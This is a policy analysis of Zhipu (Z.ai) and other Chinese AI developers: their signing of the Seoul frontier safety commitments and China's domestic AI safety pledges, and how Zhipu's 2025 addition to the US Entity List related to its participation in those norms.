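# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and the US Entity List

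## The companies, the pledges and the Entity List

Zhipu, a Beijing company that has traded as Z.ai since 2025, develops large language models. On 21 May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. It was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 signatories. On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, treating it as a threat to national security. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, and they seldom get one. Governments want both export controls and Chinese cooperation on AI risk, so it matters whether the listing made Zhipu and other Chinese developers less willing to take part in AI safety norms.

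### The developers

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019, and it began releasing its GLM series of language models in March 2021, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing office and is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List. Zhipu's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 but was still only $105 million in 2025. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong at a valuation of $7 billion. By mid-July its market value was $65 billion. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

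Six other Chinese developers recur in the evidence:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose R1 reasoning model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, the month of Zhipu's listing.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which makes the Qwen models and whose shares trade in New York.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that makes language models and video generators.
- 01.AI, a Beijing start-up that the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023.
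- Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, on the Entity List since 2019 and now, as BusinessWorld reported, at the centre of China's plans for its own AI chips.
- SenseTime, which made its name in facial recognition and later moved into language models.

### Safety pledges, frameworks and open weights

A frontier safety pledge is a public promise by a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models about how it will handle dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. No law requires a company to sign, and no regulator fines it for breaking the pledge. The pressure to comply comes from publicity, because anyone can read the promise and check whether the company has kept it.

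The main Seoul commitment was to publish a safety framework, in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it regards as intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The last resort is to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The US put Zhipu on the Entity List in the last few weeks before its framework was due, so it is hard to tell an effect of the listing from an ordinary missed deadline.

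The hosts wanted Chinese companies to sign, and their announcement stressed that the signatories included companies from "the world's two biggest AI powers". Part of the motive was diplomatic, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, presented the breadth of the group as a world first. There is also a safety argument for including Chinese companies. A threshold that only American and European companies observe does not protect against malware written with a model from elsewhere, and a company that holds back a risky model may lose customers to a rival that has made no commitments. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, argued in the same announcement that companies' thresholds need to be interoperable, so that precautions in one country also protect people in others. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would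 have to accompany it. More organisations joined later, and the British government added names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

Zhipu publishes the weights of much of what it releases, which affects what a safety pledge can achieve. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Once they are public, anyone can download the model and run it privately, and the developer can neither recall it nor monitor its use. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 without going through Zhipu, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and running them on its own servers. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, a procedure known as abliteration. A company that sells access only through its own website can tighten its safeguards when problems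 appear after release, but a company that publishes weights has to do nearly all its testing, and decide whether to hold anything back, before release.

### The Chinese bodies

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association of AI companies and research institutes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs the scheme.

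CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its leaders describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, but the resemblance is limited. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a coalition of universities, state-backed research centres and ministry think tanks whose main job was to represent China in international discussions. CnAISDA did not test frontier models itself, although CAICT and some other members did. Its exact relationship to the government was unclear, and the paper suggests that official support owed more to a wish to be included in international discussions than to worry about catastrophe. Its listed address is at Tsinghua, the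 university that Zhipu came out of.

### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, maintains the Entity List under the Export Administration Regulations. The End-User Review Committee, which includes the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, chooses the names. It can add a name by majority vote, but removing or changing one requires a unanimous vote, according to the notice that listed Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025). BIS can put an addition into force without warning the company or inviting public comment.

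To add an organisation to the Entity List under section 744.11 of the regulations, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* gives five examples, including supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons and obstructing a US inspection of where exported goods ended up. These examples are illustrative, so the committee can also act on other conduct.

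An Entity List entry places the legal duty on suppliers. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring an item "subject to" the regulations needs a licence if the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. These items include American hardware, software and technical know-how, wherever they are, and some foreign products made with American technology. For certain organisations, a footnote to the entry extends the requirement to more of those foreign products. BIS states in section 744.16 that almost none of the exceptions that let exporters supply other customers without a licence apply to listed organisations.

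How restrictive a listing is depends on the entry, which sets out the items that need a licence and how officials will review applications. Zhipu's entry carries a presumption of denial, which BIS calls the most common policy. Officials start from refusal, and the exporter has to persuade them otherwise. Other entries are less strict. The Federal Register notice that listed Zhipu also kept certain Indian nuclear facilities on the list, but with case-by-case review for controlled goods and a presumption of approval for the least sensitive ones.

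A listed organisation can ask in writing to be removed from the list. BIS may remove an organisation that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The published criteria don't include how carefully a company tests its AI models. Removal takes a unanimous vote, so one department can block it.

A committee vote to add a company to the Entity List does not always lead to a listing. The committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). DeepSeek was therefore unlisted in mid-2026 but had good reason to expect a listing.

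The other complication is that the distinction between listed and unlisted companies keeps changing. In September 2025 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended that rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS (2026) also restricted the renting of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this rule covers data centres that supply significant computing power to any company headquartered in China, whether or not the company is on the Entity List. Since November 2026, unlisted Chinese developers have therefore faced some of the pressure that only listed ones faced before.

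### The Pentagon's list

News coverage often confuses the Entity List with the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the Section 1260H list after the provision of the 2021 defence act that requires it. The 1260H list concerns whom the Pentagon buys from and does not create an export licence requirement.

Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has generally been unable to sign contracts with companies on the list, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods that contain their products either, according to Cleary's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). That law does not stop other federal agencies from buying from them. The president must now report every two years on whether companies on the list also belong on a Treasury list, which would bar Americans from trading their shares. Designated companies can still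 do business in the United States, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026). The June 2026 update expanded the list from roughly 130 entities to 188.

The two lists overlap only in part. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime and Tencent, but not Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax or 01.AI. The Pentagon calls Alibaba a contributor to China's defence industry, citing an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees CAICT. The notice does not describe the affiliation or mention safety pledges. Alibaba has sued to have its name removed, according to ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

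### Timeline

| Date | Event | Announced or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Zhipu and 15 other companies sign the Seoul commitments | UK government |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies sign the Chinese commitments | AI Industry Alliance |
| 16 January 2025 | Zhipu's Entity List entry takes effect | Federal Register |
| February 2025 | Paris summit, the deadline for safety frameworks; CnAISDA launches | Singer and colleagues |
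| 30 September 2025 | BIS extends licence rules to majority-owned and half-owned affiliates | BIS |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule | BIS |
| 8 January 2026 | Zhipu lists its shares in Hong Kong | CAISI |
| 8 June 2026 | Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to the Section 1260H list | Cleary |
| 16 June 2026 | Zhipu releases GLM-5.2 with open weights | CAISI |
| 17 June 2026 | News that Washington has held off listing DeepSeek | Stan |
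| 24 June 2026 | News of Alibaba's suit against the Defense Department | ABC News |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect | Morrison Foerster |

### Participation and implementation

Willingness to take part in safety norms can mean participation or implementation. Participation means engaging with others by signing pledges, answering outside surveys, joining safety bodies and giving evaluators access to models. Implementation means doing what the pledge says, for instance publishing a safety framework or testing a model before release. A company can easily do one without the other. Signing takes little effort, while a serious testing programme takes staff and computing power, and a developer that has become disillusioned with foreign summits may still test its models thoroughly at home. Implementation is also harder to observe from outside, since a company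 may run tests and never publish the results.

When Zhipu objected to its listing on 15 January 2025, it promised to "continue to participate in the global AI arena" while keeping to the highest safety standards, according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Did the listing change how much Zhipu and its Chinese peers took part in safety norms, or how fully they carried out the commitments they had signed?

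## What the Seoul and Chinese commitments require

Zhipu had signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments by the time the United States put it on the Entity List. The two documents overlap a good deal on testing and transparency. They differ most over what a developer should do with a dangerous model that it cannot make safe. Only the Seoul signatories promise to withhold such a model. A company could therefore abandon the Seoul commitments after a US listing, and with them the most demanding promise it had signed, while still keeping all of its Chinese commitments.

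### The Seoul text

The Seoul text begins by committing signatories to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, the only deadline it sets. A signatory can revise its approach later if it publicly explains the change. MiniMax and 01.AI had very little time to comply, because the British government added their names on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the summit began.

Signatories also affirm eight existing good practices. These include having both staff and outsiders attack a company's own model to find out how it fails (red-teaming), protecting unreleased weights from theft, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and stating publicly what a model should and should not be used for.

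Eight numbered commitments follow, grouped under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify and manage risk, and the text published by the UK government puts five commitments under it:

- I: Assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider how well safeguards work against foreseeable misuse, and should take in outside evaluations where appropriate.
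- II: Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close each model comes to them. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and take advice from trusted parties such as their home governments.
- III: Explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
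- IV: Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may carry on only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no safeguard can achieve that, they must neither develop nor deploy the model.
- V: Keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and contribute to the developing science and standards.

The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment (VI), to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to carry out the first five. The third outcome, transparency, has two. Under commitment VII, companies report publicly on implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. Under commitment VIII, companies explain what part, if any, outsiders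 play in assessing the risks and in checking that companies follow their own frameworks.

A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Zhipu is China. None of the eight commitments requires contact with a US agency, so being on the Entity List does not in itself stop a Chinese company from keeping them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the stopping clause in commitment IV as "a strong pre-commitment" that puts prevention ahead of commercial pressure. However, each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The companies also did not agree on a list of severe risks. When the summit closed, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds and gave help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example of a severe risk, according to the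 UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Their agreement did not change the companies' commitments.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". CAISI judged Zhipu to be about six months behind OpenAI, so Zhipu could argue that none of its models qualify.

### The Chinese text

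The Chinese commitments date from 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The full English text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Its six commitments are:

- I: Name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, and define "realistic safety risk baselines". Manage risk throughout development and deployment, write down the procedures for identifying and mitigating it, and take appropriate safety measures for open-source releases.
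- II: Red-team models before releasing or updating them. For large models, give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
- III: Guard training data against poisoning (tampering meant to corrupt what a model learns), encrypt operational data, and restrict access to business secrets and users' information.
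- IV: Monitor the hardware and software that the models run on, stage regular mock attacks, and prepare an emergency response.
- V: Disclose safety measures, and inform the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks.
- VI: Research the safety of new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

Commitments III and IV cover data and infrastructure in more detail than the Seoul text does, and commitment II covers updates as well as new releases. Much of this is what a bank or a hospital would want from a software supplier. The commitments do not mention testing by outside evaluators or the misuse of models to build weapons or mount cyberattacks.

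The closest equivalent to a Seoul threshold in the Chinese commitments is the "baseline" in commitment I. The Chinese phrase means a baseline that meets practical needs, and each company decides what its needs are. Companies do not have to publish the baseline, and they make no promise about what they will do with a model that fails to meet it.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose that a few weeks before a model's release, the developer's testers find that it gives serious help with making a biological weapon. Developers have already come close to this situation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

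| Step | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Define the level of severe risk that would be intolerable, with examples | Define a risk baseline, which need not mention weapons |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment | Red-team before release, with priority to reasoning and performance in fields such as healthcare and finance |
| A dangerous result | Compare it with the threshold and follow the process already set out | Follow the company's own procedure for mitigating risks |
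| Safeguards | Bring the remaining risk below the threshold | Take appropriate measures, with no set level to reach |
| Safeguards fail | Do not develop or deploy the model | No obligation to hold the model back |
| Disclosure | Report publicly on implementation, and share sensitive details with trusted parties where appropriate | Disclose safety measures and inform the public of potential risks |

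Before testing a model, a Seoul signatory should have decided what result would be unacceptable and what it would then do, an arrangement known as an if-then commitment. For example, Amazon's framework, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, covers the proliferation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Amazon undertakes not to publicly deploy a model that reaches a critical threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. A signatory of the Chinese commitments might never discover that its model poses such a risk, because a red team that tested only medical and legal advice would arguably satisfy commitment II.

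Suppose both developers do find that their models can give dangerous answers about pathogens, and testers still get those answers after the models are trained to refuse. The Seoul signatory has to keep working on safeguards or abandon the release. The other developer can record the finding, follow its procedure, mention the risk in the model's documentation and release the model on schedule without breaking any of its six promises.

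Open weights make the Seoul commitments harder to satisfy. Commitment I covers foreseeable misuse, which includes removing the refusals from a downloaded model. If a model's risk stays below the company's threshold only because of those refusals, taking the pledge seriously would probably mean keeping the weights private. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text addresses open release directly, but it calls only for appropriate measures and is written as though the release will go ahead.

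Chinese developers face constraints besides the pledge. CAICT notes in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its research report on AI safety governance, that companies complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities before a generative AI service goes online. Officials might therefore stop a launch that the Chinese commitments would permit, even though the company had not promised to hold it back.

### Seoul's influence and the missing red lines

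Scott Singer writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, citing their similar and sometimes identical language. The texts support this, although most of the parallels are with the list of good practices at the start of the Seoul document: red-teaming, reporting capabilities and limitations, and using AI to address society's problems. The Chinese text includes much less of the numbered commitments, mainly managing risk across a model's life and assigning responsibility within the company. The British government said that the Seoul commitments built on earlier American and G7 ones, so the Chinese drafters may have worked from several documents.

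According to Singer, China often launches its own version of an international effort shortly before joining it, because ideas that originate in China have more lasting legitimacy there. In 2023, for example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit. Singer thought the December commitments might likewise lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments. Ten days after the article appeared, the British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of Seoul signatories. Both had signed the Chinese text.

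Singer suggests that the absence of red lines, limits that a developer promises never to cross, may have an economic explanation. China wants AI to lift growth, and red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government was trying to show that its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies was over. Singer cites nobody who took part in the drafting.

Chinese institutions' later actions mostly fit that explanation. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), CnAISDA's founding document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines for biological and chemical dangers, among others, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Neither document binds a commercial developer. Red lines were evidently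 acceptable in Chinese policy and research papers, and the reluctance seems to have been about imposing them on companies.

There may also be a more practical obstacle to setting thresholds. CAICT observes that companies using AI systems struggle to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons, and it is hard to set a threshold without such an estimate. Yet in the same report, CAICT advises developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept. It cites OpenAI's framework, which it describes as allowing deployment only of models rated medium risk or below. CAICT recommended this kind of stopping rule as good practice thirteen months after publishing a pledge that did not include one.

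### CAICT as sponsor

CAICT drafted the Chinese commitments and has since followed up with the signatories. It asked them to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI reports that CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are safety frameworks of the kind the Seoul commitments call for. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their practices, and CAICT put 43 examples on a public website. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little about any particular company's practices.

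The British government has relied more on talks with developers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that the government expected signatories to stand by the Seoul commitments and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with all the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

CAICT's place under the industry ministry gives it influence that a foreign government lacks. Singer points out that CAICT's voluntary schemes have turned into law before. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge that became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A developer in Beijing thus has good reasons to sign regardless of foreign opinion, since the ministry is watching and the pledge may later become regulation. The Chinese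 commitments are therefore a poor gauge of how companies reacted to the Entity List, because a company angry with Washington gains nothing by refusing to sign.

CAICT also influences how people in China understand the Seoul commitments. Its 2026 report summarizes them as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and leaves out the thresholds and the stopping rule. A Chinese reader relying on that summary could easily think the Seoul and Chinese commitments are much the same.

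### The July 2025 revision

CAICT issued a new version on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other members of CnAISDA. Secrss, a Chinese security news site, reprinted the announcement and the full bilingual text as *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). Although its English title is the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, the document is a list of pledges like its predecessor, not the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul.

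The first five commitments stayed the same in substance. The sixth now includes a promise to assess the risk of people abusing AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse "in high-risk scenarios". This is the closest the Chinese commitments come to covering the biological weapon case. A developer that found such a capability could no longer say that misuse was outside the pledge, but it would still have no threshold to apply and no duty to withhold the model.

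CAICT did not define the frontier fields, but its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI. The revision also removed the references to agents and robots, along with the phrase about uncontrollable elements, which was the only hint in the December text that a developer might lose control of a system.

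The new seventh commitment requires signatories to take an active part in international discussions of AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. They also promise public education and training to help narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not. The commitment is relevant to the Entity List debate as a promise of participation. CnAISDA's members added it six months after the United States listed Zhipu, even though the United States had also listed one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in March. The institutions promoting the pledge had clearly not given up on foreign engagement, but they are research bodies and think tanks, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about the companies.

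In the Chinese preamble, self-discipline is key to winning the trust of society, while in the English one it is a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". This small difference suggests that the English version was written with foreign readers in mind, which fits CnAISDA's role as China's representative abroad.

### DeepSeek's supposed absence

The revision led to a dispute about DeepSeek. AI Frontiers treated the July event as a second round of commitments and described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from it. If so, a leading Chinese developer would have backed away from safety pledges within months of signing one. A critic of the article replied that the July document was a plan for follow-up work, not a second round, that companies had not signed it because it set out future tasks, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

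The Chinese text shows that the critic is largely right. The December 2024 document ended with a list of 17 companies, including DeepSeek, although the English version in AGORA calls it "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. The July document has no list of signatories. Its opening paragraph attributes the launch to the members of CnAISDA, and none of the founding members that Concordia AI lists is a commercial AI developer. DeepSeek was missing from the July launch in the same sense as Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu.

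The idea of a second signing may have come from the website that CAICT opened at about the same time. It listed five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) alongside the original 17, which include DeepSeek, and Concordia AI reported the increase as one of the changes in the updated version. In January 2026, however, CAICT wrote that all 22 companies had signed the December 2024 commitments, and it said of the July document only that it had led others in releasing it.

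The July document contains seven commitments and is presented as a code of conduct. In the accompanying announcement, CAICT says that it will work with "the signing companies" (签署企业) to put the new version into practice through disclosure and testing. CAICT does not explain whether all seven commitments apply to companies that signed six in December. The additions on misuse and international cooperation may therefore bind none of those companies, including Zhipu.

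## Why Zhipu was listed and how it answered

The US government gave a military reason for listing Zhipu. It did not accuse the company of developing AI carelessly, breaking its Seoul commitments or violating export law. Better safety work would not meet the published test for coming off the list. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. Neither side published evidence on whether Zhipu had worked for the Chinese military.

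### The January 2025 notice

BIS announced the listing on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and it took effect the next day. The Federal Register notice names Zhipu itself, as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine affiliates, five in Beijing and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Suppliers whose goods were already on the way to a port had until 18 February to complete the export without a new licence.

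The End-User Review Committee gave the same reason for listing all ten companies, which was that they were advancing China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". That could describe, for example, selling a language model to the army, running a joint project with a military university, or publishing research that the army later used. BIS did not specify which it meant or what each company had contributed, although one of them, Beijing Zhipu Qingyan Technology, shares its name with Zhipu's consumer chatbot.

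BIS's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), repeats the accusation without adding to it. In it, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, described the listings as a message that supporting China's military modernisation has consequences.

### The evidence for the military claim

BIS named no military customer, contract, weapon or research project in connection with Zhipu. The committee needs specific facts before it lists anyone, but it doesn't have to publish them, and some may be classified. So the public record doesn't show how strong the government's case was.

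BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explains that a company can be listed under section 744.11 without having broken the export regulations, and that the conduct in question need not involve American goods. Zhipu's listing is therefore not a finding that it smuggled chips or misused American software.

BIS gave somewhat fuller reasons for listing other Chinese organisations in early 2025. The last column of the table shows which of them also received footnote 4, an extra control on foreign-made goods.

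| Organisation | Effective date | Reason BIS gave | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu and nine affiliates | 16 January 2025 | Advancing military modernisation through AI research | No |
| Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics | 16 January 2025 | Co-developing lithography technology for making advanced chips, which would have military uses | No |
| Sophgo and related companies | 16 January 2025 | Contributing to advanced chips that help China develop weapons and surveillance, supplying Chinese public security bodies, and posing a risk of diversion to Huawei | Yes |
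| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and one other organisation | 25 March 2025 | Acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support military modernisation, and developing large AI models and chips for defence | Yes |
| Six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur | 25 March 2025 | Helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American items | Yes |

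The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, is the closest comparison to Zhipu because it also develops large models. In BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the March notice, the government accused the academy of seeking American items and building models for defence purposes. It made neither claim about Zhipu. Still, BIS did not identify a specific military unit or contract in any of these cases. Entity List notices are usually terse, so the single sentence about Zhipu does not suggest that the government's case was unusually weak.

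Later statements have added detail about Zhipu's links with the Chinese state, but not about its alleged links with the armed forces. In a June 2025 newsletter post, *Chinese Progress at the Front*, OpenAI reported that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, held numerous government contracts and helped to set national technical standards for AI. It also said that Zhipu's leaders often met Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang. OpenAI attributed the military allegation to the Commerce Department and offered no evidence of its own.

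OpenAI also had a commercial interest. It had recently launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want to develop their own AI, and it warned in its post that Zhipu was offering an alternative in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. This is a reason to be sceptical of its description of Zhipu's motives, though its account of the investment and the contracts may well be accurate.

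Kharon, a company that screens businesses for sanctions and export control risks, counted 12 public-sector AI contracts that Zhipu won in 2024, worth about 2.2 billion yuan ($307 million). That is about seven times Zhipu's revenue for the year, 312 million yuan, so the total may include work spread over several years or money due to partners. Kharon did not identify any of the buyers as military. Public bodies buy language models for many civilian purposes, so the contracts do not show that the army is a customer, though they make the allegation more plausible than it would be for a company with only private customers.

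The background section of CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 mentions neither the Entity List nor any military work, although CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS. CAISI's job was to measure what the model could do, so the omission should be treated as weak evidence.

### Zhipu's reply

Zhipu posted a statement on its WeChat account late on 15 January, according to Cash (2025), in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* includes the full text in Chinese and English. Zhipu wrote that it strongly opposed the decision, "which lacks factual basis". It then described its origins at Tsinghua, its main models since 2020, its platform for business customers and an assistant used by tens of millions of people in China.

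Zhipu's denial was about as general as the accusation. It did not mention the military, so it did not rule out having military customers or having taken part in defence research. The omission could be an evasion. It could also be innocent, because the government had named no customer or project for Zhipu to deny, and a Chinese company might find it politically awkward to distance itself publicly from its own country's army. Zhipu's account of its civilian products does not settle whether it worked with the military, since a company can sell a chatbot to the public and a model to the army.

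Zhipu argued that being on the list would have no material effect on its business because it possessed all the core technology for large models. This addresses the risk of losing access to an American model, since Zhipu had designed its own. But training and running a model also takes large numbers of advanced processors, and Zhipu did not discuss where it would get them. It was writing partly to reassure customers and investors, and a year later it sold shares to the public.

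Zhipu made its promise about safety in the last substantive sentence. In the English version, it promised to continue taking part in the "global AI arena" while following the highest safety standards and principles of fairness, transparency and sustainability. The Chinese is less cooperative in tone, because the word translated as "arena" is 竞争, which means competition, so Zhipu undertook to keep competing with foreign companies. The word for safety, 安全, also means security, and a Chinese reader could take the phrase to include protection against hacking and data leaks.

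In its statement, Zhipu did not name a standard or mention the Seoul commitments, even though its safety framework was due in less than four weeks. The statement is therefore weak evidence that Zhipu was still committed to the Seoul process. However, Zhipu did not respond to the listing by publicly renouncing its safety promises, though a sympathetic audience at home would have made that easy.

When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was added to the Entity List in March, it emphasised safety more than Zhipu had. Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that the academy argued its research was open to the public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. The academy evidently thought its safety work might help its case, at least with foreign opinion. Zhipu could have cited its Seoul signature in the same way, but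 it did not.

### Footnote 4 and foreign-made servers

Footnote 4 extends the restrictions of an Entity List entry to more hardware made outside the United States. Geopolitechs reported that BIS had applied it to Zhipu, but none of the ten Zhipu entries in the Federal Register notice carries the footnote. BIS did use the footnote in a separate notice that day, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which covers 16 organisations, most of them connected with the chip designer Sophgo. The report may stem from confusion between the two notices.

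To see what the footnote does, suppose that a Taiwanese manufacturer wants to sell Sophgo a server. It assembles the machine in Taiwan around advanced processors from a Taiwanese chip factory, and nothing in the order ever passes through the United States. The rule applies as follows:

1. The manufacturer asks whether the server or its processors are the product of American technology. A foreign item can qualify if someone made it directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Advanced chip production relies heavily on American design software and machinery, so the processors would probably qualify.
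2. It then checks who is involved in the sale. Sophgo is the buyer and has a footnote 4 entry, so the manufacturer needs an American licence to make a sale from Taiwan to China.
3. The chip factory has to consider its own sale to the manufacturer. Sophgo takes no part in that transaction, but the processors will go into equipment that Sophgo has ordered, and under the regulation as BIS publishes it, that is enough to require a licence.
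4. American officials review the applications under the policy in Sophgo's entry, which is a presumption of denial.

If Zhipu placed the same order, the footnote would not apply. The sale might still need an American licence if, for example, American parts made up a large enough share of the server's value. The United States also restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to every company in China, listed or not. The missing footnote matters mostly for less powerful processors and ordinary servers, which a foreign supplier may be free to sell to Zhipu but not to Sophgo.

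BIS did not explain why it left the footnote out. The organisations in the table that received the footnote all had some connection with chips or supercomputers, whereas BIS described Zhipu's activity only as AI research. The difference may reflect what each organisation makes.

Taiwan has since put Zhipu on its own list for strategic high-tech goods, according to Base's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, an online record that combines official screening lists and also shows the American listing. A Taiwanese supplier would need permission from its own government even if American rules allowed the sale.

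### Effects on the business

Two days after the announcement, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would hurt business confidence and cooperation abroad. Zhipu's sales show no sign that customers lost confidence. Revenue rose from 44.9 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 190.9 million yuan in the first half of 2025, most of which came after the listing. Zhipu also kept up technically. CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, 17 months after the listing.

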